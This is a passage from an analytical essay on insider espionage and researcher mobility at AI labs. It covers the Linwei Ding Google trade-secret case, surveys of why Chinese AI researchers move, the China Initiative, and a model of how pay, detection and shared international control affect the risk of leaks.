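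On 29 January 2026, after less than three hours of deliberation, the jury found him guilty on all seven counts of each offence.

### Why the judge overturned the espionage verdict

The indictment dated every theft between June 2022 and April 2023, but the dealings with state bodies that prosecutors relied on began in September 2023. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports that at a hearing in June 2026, Boome argued for the prosecution that a jury could reasonably find that Ding had conceived his plan to partner with the state as early as May 2022. Chhabria thought it a "real stretch" to infer what Ding intended in April 2023 from what he did that autumn.

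Prosecutors also argued that the December 2023 download, which came after the state contacts, was part of the same continuing crime. Chhabria answered that they had never told the jury the download was a theft. Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, said prosecutors could have fixed this at trial with "a few sentences".

The judge had the stronger argument. In May 2022 Ding was discussing a job with Rongshu, which then worked on data security and encryption. He uploaded about half of the alleged trade secrets in the first three months, before ChatGPT came out or anyone had proposed Zhisuan. He may have hoped even then to sell to the Chinese state one day, but nothing reported from the trial shows that he did.

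On 29 June, Chhabria upheld the theft convictions and refused a new trial, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 20 August, he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts, because no rational jury could have found beyond reasonable doubt that Ding, when he took the files, knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit.

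According to the August ruling, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), nothing at trial indicated that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that he meant to give trade secrets to anyone in it. At most, the judge wrote, Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" by late 2023.

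Ding's clumsiness seems to have helped him. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Adams and Brown (2026) say in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof that he meant to benefit a state. Someone who keeps changing his business plan is less likely to have followed a long-term scheme to help a government.

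The acquittal doesn't show that Ding was indifferent to China's interests. It covers only the period in the indictment, and proof beyond reasonable doubt is a high standard. If prosecutors had charged the December download as a separate theft, the state contacts would have come before that theft, and the espionage counts might have survived. Selling a supercomputer platform to a state-owned company would presumably benefit that company. Even then, Ding could have been motivated by making the sale rather than by helping China.

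### The sentence and the appeals

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*, from the Vietnamese news site Soha, reports that prosecutors had asked for 70 months and the defence for three months of home confinement. The sentencing guidelines recommended six months at most. Chhabria went higher because he saw a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", as quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. That description seems inconsistent with "disorganized and feeble", although Ding did copy files steadily for a year while his plans for using them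 kept changing.

Both sides are appealing. The Justice Department wants the espionage counts restored, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is challenging his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. If the government wins, the ruling would establish that a jury could reasonably infer Ding knew or intended that his theft would benefit China, but it wouldn't show that loyalty was his main reason.

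On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three firms linked to MiraclePlus. China's commerce ministry objected, saying the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that MiraclePlus denies having invested in Zhisuan. Prosecutors say Ding signed an agreement in November 2023 that gave a MiraclePlus affiliate 7% of Zhisuan in return for capital, so the dispute may be about whether any money was paid.

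### Ambition, with the state as a customer

Ding's patriotic language is weak evidence of patriotism because he used it to seek support. He told a government talent plan that his product would help China, and he told investors that it suited national policy. An applicant who cared only about money would have written much the same. The order of events also weakens the case for patriotism. He spent nearly two years looking for a private-sector job before he took the files, and he tried private investors before state-owned ones.

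His few private messages are more revealing. When a colleague posted a photo of the team on a high-speed train, Ding replied that it would become historic, like early pictures of Google or Apple. Another colleague compared the team to Qian Xuesen, who left the United States for China in the 1950s and helped build its missiles. Ding laughed and told him to drop the subject. He may have found the comparison silly, or not wanted it in writing, since he had also joked that he wouldn't dare go back to the United States for a while.

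After searching Ding's house, two FBI agents took him away in a police car and interviewed him. He told them that he had taken the notes "only for my career". The judge kept the interview out of the trial because the agents had not read him his rights, and Ding had good reason to deny helping a foreign state. But his statement fits his conduct over the previous three years. The evidence best supports private ambition as the main motive, with the state as a source of money and customers. Ding may also have felt some pride in helping China, or simply wanted to live there again, which would explain why he looked for work there without making him an agent of its government.

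### Whether Google could have kept him

A pay rise alone probably would not have kept Ding at Google. Rongshu offered him about $178,000 a year before bonus and stock, which is unlikely to have been much of an increase for a Google engineer in Silicon Valley. Rongshu also offered him a senior title, and with Zhisuan he could have a company of his own. Google could have matched the title or at least offered a clear route to a bigger job, and that might have been enough to keep him in 2021, when Chinese employers were turning him down.

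By 2023 Google would have found it much harder to win Ding over with money, because he wanted to be a founder and Google could only have made him a better-paid employee. Like Khan at FDO, he could also have accepted a promotion and gone on copying. He spent five months in China from October 2022, where he helped Rongshu raise money while still working for Google.

Google would also have had to know that Ding was unhappy, but he was a diligent engineer who hid his job search. Paying every engineer like him enough to stay would be expensive. Limiting how much one employee could copy would have cost less and wouldn't have required guessing what he wanted. Google had software to flag anyone whose badge and laptop were in different countries. But when an intern scanned Ding's badge in California on three days in December 2023 while Ding was in Beijing, the company didn't notice until it reviewed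 the camera footage weeks later.

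## What is known about the motives of AI researchers

Ding's trial made years of one engineer's private messages public, which rarely happens. For other AI researchers, the evidence consists of surveys about why people move between countries, counts of how many moved, and the reasons a few well-known people gave for changing jobs. This evidence is fairly informative about departures but of little use on spying, because the surveys did not include a question about whether respondents would pass an employer's secrets to another state.

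Most of the research concerns people from China working in the United States, because there are so many of them. In 2022, 38% of the top AI researchers at American organisations had graduated from Chinese universities, according to a Paulson Institute study quoted in KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

### Why researchers say they move

For *Skilled and Mobile* (2021), Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues wrote in autumn 2019 to 3,030 researchers with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading AI conferences. The 524 who replied could select any number of six factors that might matter in a decision to move abroad.

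| Factor | Share who called it important |
|---|---|
| Professional opportunities and environment | 91% |
| Lifestyle and culture | 79% |
| Political climate | 66% |
| Personal relations in the new country | 60% |
| Easy immigration, or incentives to come | 47% |
| Immigration difficulties in the current country | 24% |

The list included neither pay nor loyalty to a country. Respondents who wanted a higher salary could have ticked professional opportunities, and those who wanted to serve their country would have had to write that in under "other". The 91% therefore doesn't show that researchers care more about their work than about money. Because respondents could tick every factor, the figures measure how many people cared about each one, not how much they cared. The answers are also dated, since they predate both the pandemic and ChatGPT.

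Another survey from 2019 did include salary. For *Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent* (2020), Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot of CSET, a Georgetown University centre that studies technology and national security, questioned 254 people who had earned AI doctorates at leading American universities in the previous ten years. Respondents chose up to five considerations that had mattered most when they picked a job. The published chart compares those who stayed in the United States with those who left. It leaves out salary, along with anything that neither group put in their top five or that both chose about equally often. Salary may therefore have been unimportant to both groups, or about equally important to both.

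When the 43 people who had left the United States gave their reasons in their own words, half mentioned family, 35% mentioned research opportunities abroad, and 23% mentioned immigration problems. When Aiken and colleagues gave them a list instead, 60% rated job opportunities extremely relevant, 57% family, and 33% the American immigration system. In a group this small, each person accounts for more than two percentage points. Few of the 43 can have gone to China, because the most common destinations were Britain, Singapore, Germany and France. The survey is therefore better evidence of why people leave the United States than of why they return to China.

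Of the non-citizens who stayed to work in the United States, 60% reported significant difficulties with the immigration system, and more than three-quarters of these said the difficulties made them more likely to leave.

More recent evidence is mostly anecdotal. AI Directory's *China draws AI researchers back from Silicon Valley* reports that headhunters told the Financial Times they had moved more than 30 AI researchers from the United States to China in the past year, compared with a handful the year before. The headhunters said pay could be higher in China after tax and living costs, and that returnees also mentioned family, safety and the speed at which Chinese industry is adopting AI. This account may be skewed, because headhunters meet people who are already thinking of moving and profit from the impression that moving is common. Still, it is a reason not to assume that researchers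 who go home are giving up money to do so.

Chinese students at the 2025 NeurIPS conference in San Diego gave similarly practical reasons. One at Princeton, who was considering a job at TikTok's owner, ByteDance, told the reporter, "I can work on the frontier of AI development back in China, too." The student had also heard a rumour that staff at American companies' Beijing laboratories couldn't use the same cloud services as their colleagues in the United States, which would make a Chinese employer the better choice. Another student, who was developing sensors with military uses at the University of Florida, was considering applying for permanent residency and joining an American defence company. Neither mentioned a duty to China, though few students would mention one to a foreign journalist when the US government was revoking visas.

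### How many go home

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) followed 100 researchers who had earned their first degrees in China and were at American institutions when they published at NeurIPS in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and 3 were elsewhere.

So at most ten of the 100 left for China out of loyalty, and some of those ten presumably had other reasons. The other 90 may feel just as attached to China, but they haven't gone to work there. The count can't rule out spies among those who stayed.

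It also shows that people's plans only loosely predict whether they move. In the 2019 survey by Zwetsloot and colleagues, 53% of respondents with a first degree from China put their chance of moving there within three years above one in four. If each of them had a one-in-four chance, about 13% of the whole group would have moved by 2022. Among the 100 researchers, 10% had moved by 2025. The two groups are not identical, and the pandemic closed borders in between, but it would have been quite misleading to report the survey result as half of Chinese researchers considering a return.

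The same problem affects a newer survey of Chinese science students. *Coming Home*, an article from the Washington think tank ICAS, describes a striking reversal, with students roughly split between staying in America and returning, whereas 87% had stayed a decade earlier. This compares one group's intentions with another group's actions. The share who stay may well have declined, but it is uncertain by how much. Sheehan and Zhuang also think more of China's best students now choose not to go to America in the first place.

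Even a few returnees can matter a great deal. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and founded Moonshot AI in China in 2023. The company has raised more than a billion dollars, and many American start-ups use its Kimi models. Nothing suggests that Yang took anyone's secrets, but he did take what he had learned back to China.

### Zhu Songchun and Guo-Jun Qi

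Zhu Songchun (also written Song-Chun Zhu), a computer-vision expert at the University of California, Los Angeles, made the most prominent return to China for a state-backed project. In 2020 he joined Peking University to lead its AI institute and to help the authorities set up a new one, according to the South China Morning Post's *Artificial intelligence expert Zhu Songchun to return to China from US*. That new institute became the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI).

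Zhu has described this work in patriotic terms. A CSET study reports that he told senior state bodies his project was as important as "two bombs, one satellite", the Cold War programmes that gave China nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite. He thereby invited the kind of comparison with Qian Xuesen, a leading figure in those programmes, that Ding laughed off. But Zhu, like Ding in his talent-plan application, was addressing people who could fund his work.

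He also had a scientific reason to want his own institute. Zhu thinks most of the field is wrong to train ever larger language models on ever more data. He compares those models to parrots, which mimic words, and says general intelligence would be more like a crow, which can achieve its own goals in the world. BIGAI therefore works on learning from small amounts of data, and it has recruited about 30 leading scientists educated at American and British universities. An American university would find it hard to give one professor an institute on that scale to pursue an approach that most of the field doesn't share.

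Zhu's public statements don't separate the two motives, because both lead him to the same position. In an interview translated in CSET's *Song-Chun Zhu*, he calls the AI race a struggle to control the narrative and argues that China should explore several routes to general intelligence instead of following the American one. If he is right about the science, that is also good advice for China. BIGAI describes its mission as building intelligent agents "for lifting humanity" and doesn't mention the nation, but one would expect that on an English-language page. These statements reveal less than Ding's private messages, and Zhu's motive for leaving Los Angeles is best treated as unknown.

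Guo-Jun Qi, who left the United States after a decade to join Westlake University in Hangzhou, gave a more personal reason. In *AI expert Guo-Jun Qi leaves US for China*, Ling quotes him as saying that the university's "free-spirited atmosphere" attracted him and that he wanted to pursue "something I truly wanted to do". New employees usually praise their employers, so his account may not be fully reliable, but he gave the same kind of reason that came first in the 2019 survey.

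### Yao Shunyu and his namesake

Yao Shunyu, a physicist, joined the AI company Anthropic in October 2024 and worked on its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model. He resigned in September 2025. In a post on his website, *My infant year as an AI researcher* (2025), Yao attributes about 40% of his decision to strong disagreement with the company's "anti-china statements". He objected especially to a recent announcement that called China an "adversarial nation". He believed most of his colleagues would reject the phrase too, but wrote, "I don't think there is a way for me to stay." He declined to explain the other 60% because most of it involved internal company information.

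Yao Shunyu's resignation from Anthropic is the clearest case on record of national feeling leading an AI researcher to change employers. He moved to Google DeepMind, another American-owned laboratory, rather than to China, and was still there in June 2026, according to Tech Buzz China's *YAO Shunyu (Stanford physics)* (2026). He criticised Anthropic in public but kept its secrets. Someone can resent an insult to his country enough to resign without wanting to help that country's government or companies.

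Yao's statement deserves more trust than most spies' confessions because he wrote it within weeks of leaving and was not answering to a court or interrogator. The percentages are at most a rough impression. He also says that Anthropic had been his only job in AI and that he didn't want one laboratory to shape everything he knew, so he might have moved eventually anyway. He doesn't mention pay. A raise would not have resolved his objection to the wording, but he hasn't disclosed most of his reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether it would have resolved any of the others.

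The other Yao Shunyu was an OpenAI researcher who moved to the Chinese technology company Tencent and became its chief AI scientist. Anyone who confuses the two will think that the one who left Anthropic over its language about China went straight to a Chinese company.

### Large payments and changes of employer

Researchers' moves between American companies usually do not involve national loyalty, so they are a simpler test of how well money can retain people. The largest reported sum was for Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the transformer, the design behind most current AI systems. Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to bring him back from his start-up, Character.AI, but he left for OpenAI less than two years later, in June 2026, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind loses Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic*. He called it a difficult decision.

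Shazeer may still care about money. According to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026), Google's payment also brought over part of his team, so his own share is unclear. OpenAI may have offered him more, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public, which can make a new employee's equity very valuable. But the case shows that a payment for joining, however large, does little to keep a researcher once another company can make its own offer.

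John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures, left DeepMind for Anthropic the same week. Google had moved him from science to its AI coding team, according to Mint, which cited Bloomberg. Jumper gave no reason for leaving, though a change like that could well make a scientist look elsewhere.

Others have explained more fully why they left. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) says that Google's Brain laboratory was by far the best place to do research in an open environment when he arrived in 2018, but that much had changed in seven years, most importantly its merger into DeepMind. He went to Anthropic for a year to continue his research on how attackers can make AI systems fail. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, another researcher describes spending months asking senior people to defend the company's existing commitment against supporting killer robots, and says that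 nearly all of them declined.

Like Yao, the second researcher objected to what an employer stood for and then left openly. Joseph Rotblat did the same when he resigned from the atomic bomb project, while Theodore Hall stayed and passed on its secrets. Most people with a strong moral objection to their employer probably leave openly, as Rotblat did, though nobody could count those who stay and pass on secrets.

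Public farewell letters are a biased sample of researchers' reasons for leaving. A researcher who leaves because a rival doubled her salary has little cause to write about it, while one who leaves on principle often wants others to follow. The letters show that research conditions and conviction can be enough to make well-paid people move, but not that these motives are more common than money.

### What the China Initiative did

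In 2018 the US Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against the transfer of research and technology from American universities to the Chinese government. By September 2021 the authorities had arrested at least 16 academic scientists under the initiative, according to Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu* (2021).

Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, was the first of them to stand trial. Prosecutors charged him with fraud, not spying, for allegedly hiding work with a Beijing university while he had a contract with NASA. The FBI admitted at trial that it had kept him under surveillance for two years after he refused its request to spy for the United States. The jury could not agree, and in September 2021 the judge acquitted him. The judge said some of the government's own evidence showed that Hu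 had made no effort to hide his work in China. The University of Tennessee had cut ties with him long before the acquittal.

The case of Feng Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, was less straightforward. He travelled to China to set up a laboratory and recruit staff for Fuzhou University, where he hoped for a prestigious post, and did not disclose this on a conflict-of-interest form. A jury convicted him of three counts of wire fraud and one of making a false statement. The Independent's *Court voids last conviction of Kansas researcher* reports that the trial judge threw out the fraud convictions and an appeals court later reversed the false-statement conviction by two votes to one. The dissenting judge thought the agencies that funded Tao would have wanted to know about his other commitments. That seems reasonable, and a university could fairly discipline someone for not disclosing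 them. But the investigation began as an espionage case, and the FBI found no evidence of espionage.

The department ended the programme, which had frightened many scientists who were never suspects, after several such failures. In a survey of 1,304 US-based scientists of Chinese descent, cited by ICAS, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had considered leaving the country. In a separate 2021 survey, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them.

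The number of people the programme drove out is harder to estimate, because scientists of every background commonly consider leaving when they are unhappy with the government. *China in Transition*, published by the Japanese economic research institute RIETI, reports that the journal *Nature* polled over 1,600 researchers in the United States in March 2025 and found that about 75% were thinking of leaving. That share is higher than among the scientists of Chinese descent, although the two surveys took place in different years.

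Actual departures did rise. According to a Stanford research brief cited by ICAS, about 900 scientists of Chinese descent left the United States in 2010, 1,400 in 2015 and 2,600 in 2021. The share going to China rose from 48% to 67%, so the number going there rose from roughly 430 to 770 and then to 1,760, growing about 12% a year before 2015 and 15% a year afterwards. The trend was well under way before the Initiative and sped up only a little over the period that includes it. Three data points can't show what happened in 2018 itself, and the pandemic affected the last one. China's laboratories were also improving throughout, which would have drawn people home even if no one had suspected them.

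The fear is better documented than its effect on departures. Suspicion probably led some scientists to leave, and it must have led others who stayed to stop collaborating with colleagues in China or applying for federal money. AI researchers seem to have been less likely to leave. Sheehan and Zhuang's 100 researchers lived through nearly all of the Initiative, and 87 of them remained. Many moved from universities to companies during those years, where they no longer depended on the kind of government grants that prosecutors used as grounds for charging Hu and Tao. Higher pay is the more obvious reason for the move, but moving may also have protected them.

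### Warnings about espionage

Former US officials still consider the threat real, despite the failed prosecutions. At a House Intelligence Committee hearing in July 2026, the former homeland security official Frank Cilluffo said that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at "frontier model companies". H. R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, told the same hearing that American counterintelligence had fallen far behind, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). IANS's *US warns China stealing AI secrets* reports that David Shedd, a former intelligence official, had told lawmakers a month earlier that companies, professors and academic researchers were "all fair targets".

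Gladstone AI is a private firm that has investigated AI laboratories' weaknesses with the US government. After interviewing laboratory staff, intelligence officers and hackers, it concluded that the Chinese Communist Party had "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier laboratory, according to The Washington Times (2025). The firm had unusual access, but outsiders can't check its claim, and "penetrated" might refer to hacking rather than to employees.

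A rival can learn from a laboratory in several ways without recruiting anyone inside it. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, describes how three Chinese companies used more than 24,000 accounts to send over 16 million queries to Anthropic's models, apparently to train their own models on the answers. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of how it develops its technology. Toner, who runs CSET and once sat on OpenAI's board, lists insiders among the threats. She also says that Chinese AI scientists are innovative, and warns against assuming that Chinese progress rests only on theft.

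Toner's account of algorithmic secrets, the private techniques for designing and training models, shows how hard it is to distinguish spying from an ordinary job change. These secrets may be only a sentence or two long, and researchers frequently carry them in their heads from one employer or country to another. Limits on copying files would not prevent this. Yang went home to found a company and Shazeer moved to OpenAI, and both took valuable knowledge with them without any break-in.

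These warnings describe what a foreign intelligence service wants and tries to do, but not how often researchers agree to help. Matt Sheehan, who led the study of the 100 researchers, told the reporter at NeurIPS that "we cannot know what percentage of people are doing economic espionage". He estimated that Chinese researchers do a quarter to a third of American AI research, and found it hard to imagine that theft could take away as much as they contribute. This is a strong argument against excluding them, though it is less reassuring about a single catastrophic loss, such as the theft of a leading model's weights.

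### Why a survey could not settle it

Ball and Gerber came closest to asking directly when they asked Russian scientists about working in countries such as Iran. Someone could similarly ask AI researchers in America whether they would consider a job in a Chinese state laboratory. The answers would be useful, but they would only measure willingness to leave. Few people would admit in a survey that they might pass secrets while keeping their jobs, least of all Chinese researchers who remember what happened to Hu.

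Social scientists use list experiments to ask questions that people won't answer honestly. Half the respondents see four harmless statements, and the other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I would give my employer's confidential results to my home country if it asked." Everyone reports only how many statements are true of them, so nobody has to admit to any particular one. If the second group's average is higher by 0.05, about 5% of people probably agree with the sensitive statement.

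However, a list experiment needs a very large sample. With 524 respondents, the number who answered the 2019 survey, the margin of error would be roughly 15 percentage points either way. The managers of a project with 500 employees would worry about a single spy, who is 0.2% of the staff. A list experiment with that margin of error could not distinguish a project with no willing spies from one with several dozen.

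## Which motives an inclusion payment could reach

An inclusion payment gives a researcher something to lose, so its effect depends on how likely he is to lose it. A simple model shows how much this differs between leaving and spying. It has five quantities, all except q measured in money:

- c is the value he puts on helping the rival's cause.
- r is the rival's reward.
- b is the benefit he loses if he leaves or gets caught.
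- q is the chance that the project catches him if he spies in place.
- F is what he would pay to avoid the punishment.

If he leaves, he is certain to lose the benefit b, so he gains by leaving if c + r > b. If he spies, he loses the benefit only if the project catches him, which happens with probability q, and he then also faces punishment F. He therefore gains by spying if c + r > q(b + F).

Suppose, using invented numbers and leaving F aside, that b is $2 million and q is 0.1. A researcher would then lose $2 million by leaving, but his expected loss from spying would be only $200,000. If he cared nothing for a rival's cause, he would refuse its offer of $500,000 to leave but accept the same amount to spy.

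Punishment raises the smallest bribe that would make spying worthwhile. Suppose an employee has a 10% chance of being caught, would then lose a $2 million benefit, and would pay $5 million to stay out of prison. Spying pays only if the bribe exceeds $700,000, of which $500,000 comes from the punishment and $200,000 from the benefit. Giving 2,000 staff another $2 million each would cost $4 billion and raise that threshold by $200,000. Doubling the chance of detection would raise it by $700,000.

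Project leaders worried about spies should therefore usually improve detection before they raise pay. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends that US agencies sponsor security clearances for laboratory staff, share threat intelligence and help coordinate incident response. These measures do harm if they make loyal staff feel like suspects, as the China Initiative did.

Most staff would hate to help a rival, so for them c is a large negative number and no realistic reward would tempt them. Much of the $4 billion would go to these people, which might reward good work but would do little to improve security.

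The model doesn't apply to a sacred value, because c is then no longer a sum of money that a large enough b can outweigh. The offer may also raise c, as it seemed to in some of the backfire experiments. With the numbers above, an extra $2 million of benefit adds only $200,000 to the deterrent against spying, so an offer that insulted someone enough to raise c by $300,000 would make him more willing to spy, though still less willing to leave. Nobody has measured such an effect on real insiders. Detection and limits on access still help with a person who won't trade at any price, because they can stop him even if they don't deter him.

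### One leak or a whole team

How much it helps to remove money as a motive depends on how many people the rival needs.

Suppose a project has 2,000 insiders, each with a 0.2% chance of being ready to leak for money and a 0.05% chance of being ready to leak from loyalty to another country or cause. On average, four would be ready to leak for money and one from loyalty. If the insiders are independent, the chance that at least one is ready to leak is 1 − (1 − 0.0025)^2000, or about 99%. If payments removed every money motive, the expected number of potential leakers would fall by four-fifths, but the chance of having at least one would still be 1 − (1 − 0.0005)^2000, or about 63%.

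Limiting access does more. The table repeats the calculation for a project that lets only 200 people reach its most sensitive files.

| Chance of at least one potential leaker (illustrative) | 2,000 people with access | 200 people with access |
|---|---|---|
| Money and loyalty motives | 99% | 39% |
| Loyalty motives only | 63% | 10% |

One leaker may be enough to lose a model's weights, but building a rival team takes many people. Suppose a foreign laboratory needs 100 experienced people from the same 2,000, and that 8% would go for better pay or work and 2% from loyalty. That gives it 200 candidates. If the project matched every offer of pay or work, only the 40 motivated by loyalty would remain. The most common motive therefore matters most in recruiting a team, and evidence from surveys and actual moves suggests that people move more often for work, family or money than from loyalty.

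A rival also has a limited pool of people to hire from. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have skills relevant to advancing the frontier. If a project kept most of its staff, a rival could be short of experienced people, at least until the rival trained more.

This advantage may not last. Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any international agreement comes into force. A rival with a stolen model could then run as many copies as its chips allowed and would need far fewer people. That would make payments that keep a team together less valuable and a single leak, which such payments do little to prevent, more dangerous.

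### Matching benefits to motives

Most benefits raise b, so in the example they count for only a tenth of their value against a spy in place. A benefit that makes someone care less about helping the rival lowers c instead. If c falls by $1 million, the temptation to spy falls by the full $1 million, however unlikely the project is to catch the spy. The main ways to lower c are a share for the researcher's home state and shared control of the project.

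| Instrument | Motive it could reach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Salary and personal equity | Money, hardship | A spy in place keeps both |
| Research freedom and computing power | Ambition, curiosity | Freedom makes staff harder to audit |
| Public honour | Recognition | Much of the work is secret |
| Secure residence | Fear of losing a visa, pressure from home | Relatives abroad stay exposed |
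| A share for the home state | National loyalty | Does not satisfy someone who wants that state to win |
| Shared control | Fear of a monopoly | The leading state has to give up power |

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose the most ambitious offer to individual researchers. They would merge a leading laboratory from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and attract the best people with the highest pay, the most impressive colleagues and the most resources.

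A rich rival can match the pay more easily than the computing power. As Scher explains, many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so researchers need big training runs to test them. Someone who left the best-equipped laboratory might never learn whether her best idea worked. This won't keep everyone from leaving, though. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half took less computing capacity to develop than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide.

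Researchers may also care who runs the project. Forethought suggests that international sponsorship would help recruit talented Americans who don't want to work for a purely American government project, and would make them more willing to accept burdensome security. It adds that this could be especially effective if the president were unpopular among AI researchers. If that's right, a project could gain some loyalty and cooperation with security without paying anyone more.

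Secret work is hard to honour publicly, but this is less of a problem in safety research. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think plans for an international monopoly on advanced AI face some of the same obstacles as the old plans for international control of atomic energy. They are more hopeful about joint safety research, and would start by bringing Chinese experts into existing forums on the subject. No state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligent system, so a leaked safety method would usually do little harm. A foreign researcher could publish such work and take public credit for it without access to the weights. Safety and capability research do overlap somewhat, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful.

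A visa tied to the job is part of b, because a researcher who leaves loses it. Permanent residence gives her less to lose by changing jobs, since she keeps it if she resigns. It could still be worth granting, because immigration trouble was a common complaint in the 2019 survey of AI doctorate holders, and someone who can stay whatever happens is harder for a foreign government to pressure.

### What a share for the home state would have to offer

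A patriot may care about a benefit to his country even if none of it reaches him. Forethought's terms would give China, for free, less than 1% of the equity. Under the model in Bostrom's (2025) *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, rival states and their citizens could buy shares in the leading company, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Bostrom sees this as an alternative to resentment and open hostility. But investors would have to pay for these shares, so their country would gain only what the shares return beyond their price.

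The owners would also have to trust the host government not to seize their holdings. Bostrom relies on existing property law, backed by public pledges and by data centres in several countries, whose governments could seize them if the United States broke its word. *Open Global Investment comparisons and criticisms* reports the objection that such protection doesn't hold everywhere. China, for example, limits foreign investment. The objection is stronger against a company based in China than against Chinese investment in an American one, but a Chinese investor would also have doubts about the US government.

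Similar doubts apply to a promise of free money. Only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the UN's target for foreign aid in 2023, according to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI. If a researcher thinks his country has an even chance of never receiving its share, the promise has only about half its intended effect on him.

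How a project presents the share may also matter. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, July 2026) argues that everyone in the world has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. One reason it gives is that inventions grow out of a "global tree of knowledge", a collective practice that belongs to no single country. A payment offered on those grounds would look less like a bribe, which might avoid some of the anger seen in the backfire experiments.

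But a project can't easily withdraw something it has said everyone is owed. If the project never withdraws the share, the share isn't part of b and can help only by making the researcher less resentful on his country's behalf. A treaty might therefore promise every country a modest share unconditionally, in recognition of the moral claim, and deter violations by offering further benefits, such as trade in AI products, only to countries that keep the rules.

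### What counts as shared control

The claim to benefit that Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe is separate from any right to a say in how a technology is governed. For someone who fears a monopoly, as Theodore Hall said he did, the say matters more than the benefit. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* speculates that the first project to build superintelligence might be able to disarm every other military power without bloodshed. The winner could then stop paying out a share of its profits whenever it chose.

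Forethought's plan for a joint project would limit American power. The United States could settle ordinary questions alone with its 52% share. But major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. Leaders of all the founding members could also shut down the data centres with kill switches.

These limits depend mainly on America's allies. The United States and the other founders would together hold 67% of the equity, just enough to carry a major decision without anyone else. Companies and individuals who bought shares would have no vote, so the founders' share of the votes would be even higher. This could reassure someone who feared what Washington might do alone, but not someone who thought Beijing should be able to block decisions.

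Bostrom separates money from power even more sharply. In his example, anyone in the world could buy shares with one vote each, while other shares with the same claim on profits would have 10 or 1,000 votes. An investor who held only one-vote shares could grow rich and still have almost no say.

Goldstein and Salib's proposal comes much closer to answering the fear of a monopoly. Each superpower would get its own version of the joint laboratory's model and a roughly equal share of the computing power for running it. A researcher would have much less reason to steal for a country that already had the model and the means to use it.

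Publishing more would also leave less to steal. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario released in July 2026, recommends that the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote it, argues for a verified deal in which both countries slow down, become radically transparent and spread AI broadly, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026).

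In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman doubts that such a bargain is available. Access to algorithms and time for Chinese firms to catch up would make the deal attractive to Beijing, but these are the concessions Washington is least likely to accept. Beijing would see a deal that kept a decisive American lead as containment. Shared control in general has the same problem. A project can offer salaries and visas without changing who is ahead, but the benefits most likely to persuade a nationalist or someone who fears a monopoly require the leading state to give up part of its lead.

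### Whether inclusion lets in more spies

Klaus Fuchs reached Los Alamos as a member of the British mission, and a joint project would also have to admit people chosen by other governments. Forethought concedes that more actors could make information security harder. At the illustrative rates above, adding 1,000 insiders would raise the chance that the project includes someone who might leak out of loyalty from 63% to 78%, and the rise could be larger if a rival government picked some of them to leak.

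*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers the same trade-off for an American project that includes allies. The allies could share the cost, and Britain and Canada could contribute talent and long-standing intelligence ties, but all of the allies would also expect access and a say in decisions. The paper lists security among the drawbacks and says these can be reduced to some extent. Bostrom, for example, would let the host government vet technical staff.

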